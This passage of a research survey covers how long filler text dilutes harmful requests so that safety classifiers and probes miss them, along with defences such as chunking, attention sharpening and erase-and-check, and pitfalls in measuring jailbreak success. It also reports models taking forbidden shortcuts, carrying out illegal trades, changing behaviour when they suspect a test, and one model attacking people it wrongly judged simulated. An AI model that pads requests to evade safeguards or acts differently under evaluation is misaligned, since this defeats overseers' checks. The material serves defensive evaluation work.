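| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 95.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 98.3 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 56.9 |
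| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Averaged over the 13 models, the false-alarm rate on harmless texts was about 14 percent at both the shortest and the longest length. The drop in detection therefore lowered Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, from 0.62 to 0.12. At the longest length, these classifiers were not much better than chance at separating harmful from harmless texts.

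On texts of 32,768 words, 39.7 percent of WildGuard's outputs were not valid labels, and the researchers counted each of these as a wrong answer. A company could instead block any text that produces an invalid output, which would stop more harmful texts but also many harmless ones.

The drop was 50.94 points with filler and 17.91 with repetition. If the effects of length and dilution add up, length accounts for about a third of the drop with filler and dilution for the rest. Length may account for more than that, because each repeated copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm.

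None of the simple rules fits these results. A classifier that reacted to any harmful part would have caught as many harmful texts after dilution as before. A 100-word harmful text makes up about 0.3 percent of a 32,768-word input, so a classifier that took a plain average would have missed nearly all the harmful texts at that length, but GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught more than two thirds.

### From attention to the label

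Attention can produce this intermediate result. Suppose a text has *h* harmful tokens and *f* filler tokens, and the token from which the classifier produces its label gives each harmful token *w* times as much attention as a filler token. Leaving aside the template, the harmful text receives this fraction of the attention:

*hw* / (*hw* + *f*)

If there are 50 harmful tokens and each has 20 times the weight of a filler token, *hw* is 1,000. The harmful text then gets half the attention when there are 1,000 filler tokens. With 10,000, it gets only about 9 percent, though it makes up just 0.5 percent of the tokens. A fixed preference for harmful tokens slows dilution, but enough filler will still overcome it.

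Chen and colleagues measured this in six classifiers. As the texts grew 128 times longer, the deciding token's attention to the harmful text fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. Equal attention to every token would have produced a much larger fall. In Needle-Repeat, which repeats the harmful text, attention to that text rose instead. This is weak evidence that length alone does no damage, because Needle-Repeat contains no filler that could draw attention away.

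A classifier's margin is its score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and a positive margin produces the label "unsafe". Adding filler lowered the margins on harmful texts in all six classifiers, and in several classifiers many margins became negative. Repetition did not consistently lower the margins.

Attention, margin and recall all decline as filler makes a text longer, so they would correlate even if none of them affected the others. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of each quantity that length predicts and correlate the rest. Across 48 data points (six classifiers at eight lengths each), the partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

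These figures make it unlikely that a shared trend with length fully explains the correlations. They don't show that weaker attention causes missed detections, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistent with that causal chain, not proof of it. The 48 points come from only six models, and a better-trained classifier might have both higher attention to harmful text and higher recall for some other reason. Calculating the correlations within each classifier would remove that possibility. The correlation between margin and recall is the least informative, since the sign of the margin determines the label.

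### Changing what the classifier can see

The researchers also hid parts of texts that were 8,192 words or longer. The six classifiers caught 47.8 percent of the harmful texts with nothing hidden. They caught 70.2 percent when the researchers hid the filler, leaving only the harmful content and the template, and 24.0 percent when the researchers instead hid the harmful content and showed an equal amount of filler.

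Chen and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from keeping the harmful evidence, not from shortening the input. This comparison can't establish that, because a classifier can't detect harmful text it doesn't see, however short the input is. Needle-Repeat is better evidence on this point.

The classifiers still labelled 24.0 percent of these inputs unsafe with the harmful passage hidden, so some of the original 47.8 percent were probably labelled unsafe for reasons other than that passage. Recall in very long texts may therefore overstate how often a classifier finds the harmful passage.

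The researchers also changed the classifiers' attention directly. They ranked each classifier's attention heads by how strongly each head favoured harmful tokens over filler tokens, and selected the top 5 percent across all lengths. Multiplying these heads' attention to the harmful text by 2, 4 and 8 raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

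This is good evidence that attention in the selected heads affects the label. But the gain is much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the filler, so these heads account for only part of the problem. The control is also somewhat weak, because a random head may give the harmful text so little attention that multiplying it by eight makes little difference. Adding the same absolute amount of attention to both groups of heads would be a fairer comparison.

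### Position and type of filler

The classifiers had more trouble detecting harmful text in the middle of a prompt than at either end. This gap grew from 6.67 points at 256 words to 30.88 points at 16,384 words. For responses, it grew from 0.10 to 17.92 points, mostly because the classifiers did better on harmful text at the beginning.

At the longest prompt length, recall for harmful text at the end of the prompt dropped from 55.49 to 31.27 percent, which weakened that position's advantage. This may have happened because some software cuts off input that exceeds a model's limit, starting from the end, but Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

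Chat models had a similar weakness when translating documents with a hateful passage in the middle. The classifiers' results also don't fit a rule based on only the first part or only the last. But the beginning of a text seems to get extra weight, especially in responses.

Recall averaged 1.73 to 4.45 points higher, depending on length, with filler on the same subject as the harmful text than with random filler. Chen and colleagues suggest that related filler keeps the classifier sensitive to risk. The average rule predicts the same result, because text on a sensitive subject should score a little higher for harmfulness than text about something else.

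In the LongSafety experiments, by contrast, chat models were less safe with a related document than with random words. This gives some support to the idea that the document made them less safe by supplying material for an answer, which a classifier doesn't write. However, the two studies used different models and texts.

Recall also fell with other kinds of filler, so the choice of Wikipedia doesn't explain the overall decline. In a smaller test on six classifiers, the drop between the shortest and longest texts was 41.3 points with chat conversations, 34.7 with computer code and 33.0 with Chinese text. For the main test, however, the researchers discarded every passage that any of several classifiers marked unsafe. If classifiers score a text by something like an average over its content, this filler would hide a harmful request better than ordinary documents would.

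### Length without dilution

*Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition alone can make some small classifiers, mostly trained on short inputs, relabel malicious prompts as benign. The larger classifiers in Needle-Repeat did better, still catching about two thirds of the harmful texts at the longest length. Dilution can't explain the failures on repeated text in either study, but the text's strange form may contribute to them as well as its length.

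Testing with long prompts that are harmful throughout avoids the artificial repetition. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a method that compares the last token's activations with those from 50 allowed and 50 rejected example prompts. Averaged over two small models, its AUROC fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

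A separate method based on text embeddings could identify harmful prompts about equally well from their first, middle or final 256 tokens. Most of these long prompts therefore did not hide one harmful sentence in harmless text. They were not simply harder to judge either, since the embedding method scored 0.785 on them from their first 256 tokens alone. (That shortcut works only because the harm starts early. It would miss a harmful request after a long harmless opening.)

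The main problem seems to have been that the example prompts were short. As a prompt gets longer, its last-token activations shift for reasons unrelated to harm, so short examples are a poor comparison for long prompts. When Ronchetti used longer examples for long prompts, AUROC rose to 0.722. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further to 0.828. Length can therefore cause failures without dilution, at least in a classifier calibrated on short text.

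### Four classifiers in front of chat models

Chu and colleagues tested whether a classifier could stop harmful passages before they reached the models in their translation experiments. They used Llama Guard 1, 2 and 3 from Meta and OpenAI's Moderation API. They gave the classifier each of the 94 hateful passages either alone or as the second of four passages, where the other three were news text of 250 to 350 words each. In a third condition, the classifier checked the mixed text in chunks of at most 300 words.

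The researchers counted harmful translations from nine chat models rather than the classifiers' errors. A harmful translation occurs only when the classifier misses the passage and the chat model translates it. The classifier receives the same input whichever chat model it is paired with, so the highest count among the nine models is the best guide to how many passages it missed. The table gives that count, out of 94.

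| Classifier | Passage alone | Passage among news text | Mixed text checked in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 | 92 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 74 | 3 |
| Moderation API | 0 | 5 | 1 |

With Llama Guard 2 screening the prompts, Qwen3 produced harmful translations of 92 of the mixed texts, and Gemma of only 9. The classifier had let through at least 92 texts, so Gemma's low count reflects its own caution. Llama Guard 3 missed the harmful passages in at least 74 of the texts, which were roughly 1,100 words long, so it caught at most 21 percent. This is broadly in line with its 37.7 percent recall at 1,024 words in Benign-Fill, given that the two tests used different harmful texts.

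The Moderation API performed well, but the test favoured it because Chu and colleagues had included only passages that the API flagged. Its perfect score on the passages alone was therefore almost guaranteed, and it may also have started with a larger margin on the mixed texts. Passages selected by people or a different classifier would allow a fairer comparison.

The researchers also don't report testing for false alarms. A classifier that blocked every document would score zero in all three columns. To interpret the improvement from chunking, one would need to run the same procedure on four harmless news passages and count how many the classifier blocked.

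### Averaging the scores of tokens

A probe can score each token for harmfulness, and its designer then has to choose how to combine the scores. Taking the mean applies the average rule, so adding harmless text can dilute the score of a harmful request.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested such a probe on the activations of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They appended harmless sentences to harmful prompts. The probe still detected the prompts with two added sentences, but it flagged 81 percent of them with four, 30 percent with six and 6 percent with eight.

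The features that indicate harm were still present. The mean score for harmful prompts fell from 7.86 to −3.8, but harmless prompts scored far lower, at −23.69. The original threshold, near zero, was too high. When Bosco and Srinivasan lowered it to about −18, at which 1 percent of harmless prompts are flagged, the probe flagged every harmful prompt they tested, even with 256 added sentences.

This result is less reassuring than it seems. Bosco and Srinivasan explain that as filler accumulates, the mean approaches the filler's own average score, which is above the new threshold. Taken literally, this means the probe would also flag the filler on its own. But the filler may score higher only because it follows a harmful request whose traces remain in the running state. Sending 256 sentences of filler without a harmful request would show whether the probe still flags it.

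Their other remedy gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. If *s*ₜ is the score of token *t*, the combined score is

Σ *a*ₜ*s*ₜ, with *a*ₜ = exp(τ*s*ₜ) / Σ exp(τ*s*ⱼ)

The weights *a*ₜ add up to one, and τ controls how much more weight high scores get. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 8 and 9,000 filler tokens each score −4, with τ set to 1. The ordinary mean is about −3.99, almost the same as for filler alone. The weighted score is about 7.93, because each harmful token gets about 160,000 times the weight of a filler token. In the experiment, the weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 added sentences, above the threshold of 6.

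Bosco and Srinivasan call this method invariant to dilution by construction. That is slightly too strong, because an enormous amount of filler would eventually lower the score in the example. The greater practical risk is a false alarm, because a method that relies mainly on the highest-scoring tokens can be thrown off by a few misleading ones, and a long harmless document is more likely to contain them.

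In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For the long tests, they combined requests with code repositories in prompts of up to about a million tokens. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
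|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Learned attention weights | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Sum of the highest score from each of 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Highest weighted average over ten adjacent tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Learned attention weights, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

The probe that judged each prompt by its highest-scoring token caught every long attack, so harmful tokens still stood out among a million others, and averaging had hidden them. But this probe also flagged 82.1 percent of long harmless prompts, which would make it useless in practice. Taking the highest average over ten adjacent tokens worked much better, probably because one misleading token can't get a prompt flagged on its own.

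Training on long prompts also fixed the attention-weighted probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. The ten-token method needed only short training prompts. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of a probe to classify every prompt also worked at this length, but the cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55.4 percent of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest overall error by using a probe first and sending only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent, to a language model. The error bars are wide, so this combination may not be more accurate than Flash alone, but it is much cheaper.

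### Checking in chunks

Chunked checking divides a text into pieces, runs the classifier on each, and flags the whole text if any piece is unsafe. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed this method, called the maximum rule, for spam. Chunking makes a harmful request a larger share of the classifier's input. A 100-word request is about 0.3 percent of a 32,768-word text but 39 percent of a 256-word chunk that contains all of it.

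Every extra chunk also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 72 percent of harmless texts with 128 chunks (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). An error rate of 0.1 percent per chunk would lower that figure to about 12 percent.

Chen and colleagues tried four chunk sizes on the six classifiers. The table gives the average results at 32,768 words. F1 combines precision and recall for harmful texts.

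| Chunk size in words | Number of chunks | F1 for harmful texts | Harmless texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chunking | 1 | 40.2 | about 16 |
| 512 | 64 | 77.5 | 34.9 |
| 256 | 128 | 78.1 | 45.4 |
| 128 | 256 | 77.4 | 57.7 |
| 64 | 512 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

F1 hardly changes between the largest and smallest chunks, although false alarms more than double. One reason is that 58 percent of the test texts are harmful, which limits the effect of false alarms on precision. Harmful texts are much rarer in ordinary traffic. If one long text in a hundred were harmful, splitting texts into 512-word chunks would produce about 35 false alarms per harmful text, even if every harmful text were caught. Many of the harmless test items come from benchmarks whose items are designed to sound harmful, which may make false alarms more common than in ordinary use. But the Wikipedia filler had already passed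 a filter, so it may produce fewer false alarms than real documents would.

### Sharpening selected attention heads

Another option is to make the heads that favour harmful text even more selective. In those heads only, the software divides the attention scores by a temperature below one before converting them to weights, which increases the differences between the scores. At a temperature of 0.5, a token that had 20 times the weight of another would have 20², or 400, times the other's weight. In the earlier example, the share of attention on 50 harmful tokens among 10,000 filler tokens would rise from 9 to 67 percent.

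This method can be used without knowing where the harmful text is, unlike the experiment that multiplied attention to that text. But it requires access to the classifier's internals, so it cannot be used on a service such as the Moderation API. It would also strengthen attention to a harmless token if the same heads attended to it strongly.

Chen and colleagues chose settings for both methods based on the length of the text and whether it was a prompt or a response. They also kept the ordinary check of the whole text and accepted any "unsafe" verdict from it. The first row of the next table averages F1 or recall over five collections of long texts, including two that contain only attacks.

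| Measure | Ordinary check | With chunking | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection score | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.3 |
| Tokens processed at 32,768 words, relative to one check | 1 | 2.94 | 1.76 |
| Harmless texts flagged in Benign-Fill, all lengths (%) | 16.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 |

Chunking detects more, but it takes more compute and raises more false alarms. Most of its benefit doesn't depend on carefully choosing settings, since one fixed chunk size scored 82.2. On two collections of long model responses, however, sharpening reduced false alarms, from 26.3 to 20.4 percent and from 24.9 to 15.8 percent.

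The effect of chunking varied widely between classifiers, which the averages across them don't show. Chunking raised NemotronGuard V3's average score by 40.0 points but lowered that of PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, by 0.1. Much of YuFeng-XGuard's gain came from one attack collection on which 88.1 percent of its outputs were invalid without chunking. On that collection, chunking mainly fixed the output format, which is useful but provides little evidence about dilution.

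*Prompt Overflow* (2026) points out that all chunked checking assumes at least one chunk contains enough evidence of harm by itself. A request split across two chunks may not meet this condition, though overlapping the chunks can help. Overlap can't help with harm that arises only from combining distant parts of the text, so detecting that harm requires a check of the whole text.

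## Consequences for evaluating jailbreaks and defences

Many jailbreaks add text to a harmful request. Ordinary text can also weaken a refusal or hide a request from a classifier, so some of a jailbreak's success may come from the length and position of the added text rather than its content. The attack success rate, the fraction of harmful requests for which an attack yields a harmful response, doesn't separate these causes.

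### Baselines for an attack

The most useful comparison for a jailbreak that adds text to a request is the same request with ordinary text of the same length in the same position. Suppose a model gives harmful help for 4 percent of requests sent alone and 30 percent when 2,000 tokens of attack text come first. If 2,000 tokens of encyclopedia prose in the same place produce 22 percent, ordinary prose can account for 18 of the 26 extra percentage points, leaving 8 for the attack's wording. A researcher who used 200 tokens of prose, or put the prose after the request, might have found a much lower baseline and attributed nearly the whole increase to the wording. Random tokens, like the random suffix in the refusal-direction experiments, also control for length, but they can confuse a model or look suspicious, so it is better to test both random tokens and ordinary prose.

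The baseline also needs as many attempts as the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can meaningfully compare two attack success rates if the rates estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Many published comparisons don't meet the first condition. One study reported a success rate of 89 percent for a new attack on Llama-2-13B's chat version and 31 percent for an older attack. But the new attack drew 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the older attack got one response. If each response had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

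They then tested Llama-2-7B's chat version on 160 requests without any attack, drawing 50 responses to each with a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88 percent on this model, and most of the others less than 60. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 means little. But the result is a good reason to ask whether a jailbreak with many attempts does better than repeating the request.

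The 83 percent probably overstates how often repetition would defeat refusals of plainly harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues themselves criticise the 160 requests, some of which ask only for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven of the others borderline and two clearly acceptable.

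Repeated attempts can also magnify the effect of filler. If filler raises the chance of a harmful response from 1 percent to 5 percent per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in 50 attempts rises from 39 percent to 92 percent. A reader who saw only the second pair of figures could wrongly conclude that filler had nearly eliminated refusals.

### What the judge counts as success

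The person, program or model that decides whether a response is harmful (the judge) makes mistakes. If α is the true rate of harmful responses, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful responses half of the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. The measured rates of harmful responses are nonetheless 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. Its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR 0.16 on the first model, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

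Filler could cause the same problem within a single model. Suppose the judge correctly flags 90 percent of harmful responses. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless responses to prompts without filler, but 20 percent of those to prompts with filler, because more of them are incoherent. If the true rate of harmful responses is 10 percent in both cases, filler raises the measured rate from about 11 to 27 percent.

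Judges sometimes report a successful jailbreak when there was none. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judge flagged replies that contained only special tokens, until the researchers filtered them out. They also cite work in which made-up answers led common judges to report success, and suggest that attacks using nonsensical text may produce more such answers. A judge that treats every reply without a refusal as a success makes a similar error on omissions, where the model does the harmless task and never mentions the harmful one. Partial compliance can also mislead a judge, since the reply contains both a refusal and some help.

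Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. In a concatenation test, a researcher should also report it for each order and length. People could label a sample of responses from each condition to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates, and then correct the rates measured with that judge.

### Defences that pass on short prompts

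A developer who compares defences only on short prompts can choose one that fails on long prompts. In the tests of classifiers on padded texts, WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at the shortest length but caught almost none of the harmful texts at the longest, where GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught most of them.

An overall average can hide a defence's weakness on long prompts, even when the test set includes a few of them. A defence that catches 98 percent of short harmful prompts and 25 percent of long mixed ones will score about 94 percent on a test set where one prompt in twenty is long and mixed. An attacker can make every prompt long and mixed, so the 25 percent figure is the one that matters for security.

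When a mixed prompt gets through, the developer needs to know which defence failed. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, divide defences into four checkpoints. Two examine the input and two examine the output. In each pair, one looks for particular wording and the other for harmful intent. The researchers aim each test prompt at one checkpoint and infer from the results which checkpoints are weak. They also grade responses on four levels instead of two, so a refusal that leaks some harmful information does not count as a complete refusal.

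The diagnosis is indirect, because Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested commercial models from outside and could not see which defences the models had. If the checkpoints work in sequence, as the framework assumes, a harmful reply that reaches the user has passed all four. A successful attack on one checkpoint therefore also shows that the other three failed to stop it.

A developer with access to the whole system can record the input classifier's verdict, the model's reply and the output classifier's verdict separately for each prompt. This is especially useful for mixed prompts because filler may affect each defence differently. Filler may hide a request from the input classifier, but an output classifier that reads only the reply does not receive the filler. The reply may be almost entirely harmful, or it may also include a long summary of the filler that lowers the harmful share, so a test should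 include both kinds of reply.

### A guarantee against added text

Some defences come with a proof that added text can't defeat them, at least up to a certain length. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced one called erase-and-check. It uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe, and its simplest version protects against text added at the end:

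1. Choose *d*, the largest number of added tokens to protect against.
2. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
3. Run it again with the last token deleted, then the last two, and so on up to *d*.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these *d* + 1 versions.

Suppose the filter flags a 12-token request, and an attacker adds five tokens that make the filter miss it. With *d* = 20, one of the shortened versions lacks exactly those five tokens, so it is the original request. The filter flags that version, and the software rejects the prompt. It makes no difference which five tokens the attacker chose, because none of them are left in that version. For any added suffix of at most *d* tokens, therefore,

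detection rate of erase-and-check with the suffix ≥ detection rate of the filter without it.

A developer can calculate the guaranteed rate without running any attacks, by testing the filter on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as one filter, and it caught 92 percent of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, caught all 120 of its unaltered test requests. But when they ran DistilBERT without any erasing and added 20 tokens optimised to defeat it, it labelled every harmful prompt safe.

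The proof doesn't depend on what the suffix contains, so it also covers ordinary filler after a request. This version doesn't cover filler before the request, because deleting tokens from the end removes the request first. A more general version tries deleting each block of up to *d* tokens from anywhere in the prompt, and the most general one tries deleting every combination of up to *d* tokens.

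The number of checks grows quickly as more kinds of deletion are allowed. With *d* = 20, the simplest version needs 21 checks, while deleting blocks from anywhere in a 100-token prompt needs about 2,000. Deleting any six tokens from that prompt can be done in about 1.2 billion ways. Even with the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues needed an average of 28 seconds per prompt to check all combinations of up to six tokens.

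The guarantee is mostly impractical for the amounts of filler in the long-prompt experiments. Protecting against 6,000 tokens of filler at the end of a prompt would take 6,001 checks, and deleting every possible block from a 6,000-token prompt would take about 18 million. Checking the prompt in chunks takes far fewer checks but has no such guarantee, because there may be no chunk that exactly matches the original request.

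As with chunks, each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. "Where can I buy a bomb calorimeter?" is about a laboratory instrument, but it sounds alarming without its last word. In the simplest version with *d* = 20, the method still labelled 97 percent of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98 percent with DistilBERT. Accuracy with Llama 2 fell faster when the method deleted blocks from anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT stayed more accurate, probably because Kumar and colleagues had trained it on shortened safe prompts as well as whole ones. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, and a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as XSTest, would be a harder test.

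Some of erase-and-check's false alarms are inherent in the method. If a user quotes a threat and then asks how to report it to the police, one of the shortened versions of the prompt may contain only the threat. If the filter flags that version, erase-and-check rejects the prompt, even if the filter correctly judges the whole prompt to be harmless. An innocent explanation at the end of a prompt can't override the flag, because then an attacker's suffix could too.

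The guarantee covers only requests that the filter catches in their original form, so with Llama 2 it leaves out 8 percent of the harmful test requests. It also does not cover additions longer than *d* or requests that the attacker has reworded instead of extending.

Kumar and colleagues also developed three faster variants, which lack the guarantee. RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened versions. When it checked 30 percent of them, it caught more than 90 percent of harmful prompts with optimised suffixes, although the sample would include the exact original request only about 30 percent of the time. The filter must therefore often detect a harmful prompt once most of the suffix is removed. GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most increases the filter's harmfulness score. After nine rounds, it caught over 94 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged fewer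 than 4 percent of safe ones. GradEC chooses which tokens to delete by using the filter's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect its output.

These results apply to the attack that Kumar and colleagues tested. An attacker who knew about RandEC or GreedyEC could look for text that defeats both the filter and the deletion procedure. The original method rules this out for any suffix within its limit, which is the main advantage of a proof over a test.

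### Whether a model follows the rule or the wording

A model may also pass or fail a test because of the test's exact wording. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* tests this with an insider trading scenario that other researchers published in November 2023. Aithos made 200 versions with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. It gave each version to each model 100 times and counted how often the model carried out the illegal trade. A model that followed the rule against insider trading would refuse every version.

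Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Llama 2 broke the rule more often as the prompts got longer, but did no worse on the published wording than on others of similar length. Qwen 3 almost never broke the rule on the much shorter or much longer versions, but broke it in about 31 percent of runs with the published wording and at similar rates with others of similar length. Llama 3.3 also almost never broke the rule on the much shorter versions, but broke it more than 85 percent of the time on the published one. Its results on the much longer versions are unclear, because Aithos describes them in one place as near-perfect refusal and elsewhere as high and variable violation rates.

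Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 may have seen the scenario in training and developed a blind spot around it, but the study doesn't show that the scenario was in either model's training data. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published wording, although Aithos believes this model could not have seen the scenario. For such cases, Aithos proposes that the original combination of length, structure and framing happens to be very effective at producing violations.

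The same explanation could account for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Researchers studying a bad behaviour have reason to keep a scenario that reliably produces it, and most rewordings would then work less well. One could test this by writing a new scenario that produces violations just as often, keeping it unpublished and rewording it in the same way. If models again did worst on the original wording, exposure in training would not be needed to explain the pattern.

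A hundred runs of the published prompt measure Llama 3.3's violation rate on it to within about 7 percentage points, but that rate is a poor guide to how the model treats the same request in other words. A concatenation test should therefore use many requests and several wordings of each, including some unpublished ones.

The rewordings also change prompt length without adding unrelated filler. Llama 2 had a higher violation rate on longer prompts, which is further evidence that length can matter even when no filler dilutes the request, though the longer versions may also have differed in detail or emphasis.

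### Prompts that look like tests

People don't normally write a paragraph about bridges and follow it with a request for help with a violent crime. A model may recognise such a prompt as a test and respond differently than it would to a real user.

Current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, describes recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

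A model that suspects it is being tested will not necessarily change its behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success rates. Telling them what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect stated objectives shifting them in opposite directions.

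*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which one line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34 to 7 percent of runs. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's.

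In 43 percent of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

None of these studies used stitched prompts, so applying their results to concatenation tests is an inference. A model may recognise from the mismatch between the two parts that the prompt is a test of refusal. It might then refuse more often than it would if the same request appeared in a real user's document, and the test would overstate its safety. But a model might also refuse less often if it concludes that no real people are involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues,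 2026), which examined a security incident during AISI's testing, found that Claude Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning. By that standard, harmful compliance with a stitched prompt is a failure whatever the model believed about the prompt. Refusal of a stitched prompt is weaker evidence, because the model might not refuse the same request from a real user.

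Experimenters can reduce the problem by using combinations that people might plausibly send, such as an email that asks several questions. If the model's reasoning is visible, they can also count how often it mentions being tested in each condition. An order effect would be hard to interpret if B+H made the model suspicious much more often than H+B did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analysed whether models can distinguish evaluation scenarios from real deployment. Researchers could do something similar here by mixing stitched prompts with real ones and asking the model to identify which are stitched.

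### A reporting standard

Anyone who publishes a concatenation test, or claims that a jailbreak or defence works on mixed prompts, should report at least the following.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Order | Separate results for H+B and B+H, and any text outside the user's message |
| Harmful share | The fraction of tokens in the harmful part, and how many tokens that is |
| Length | The total number of tokens, with separate results for each length |
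| Filler type | The source and subject of the filler, and whether it includes a task |
| Scoring rule | The labels, the number of attempts per request, how the attempts combine into one score, and the judge's error rates in each condition |
| Benign performance | How often the model completes a harmless request in the same position with the same filler |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of the filler alone, and of harmless prompts that contain alarming words or quoted harmful text |
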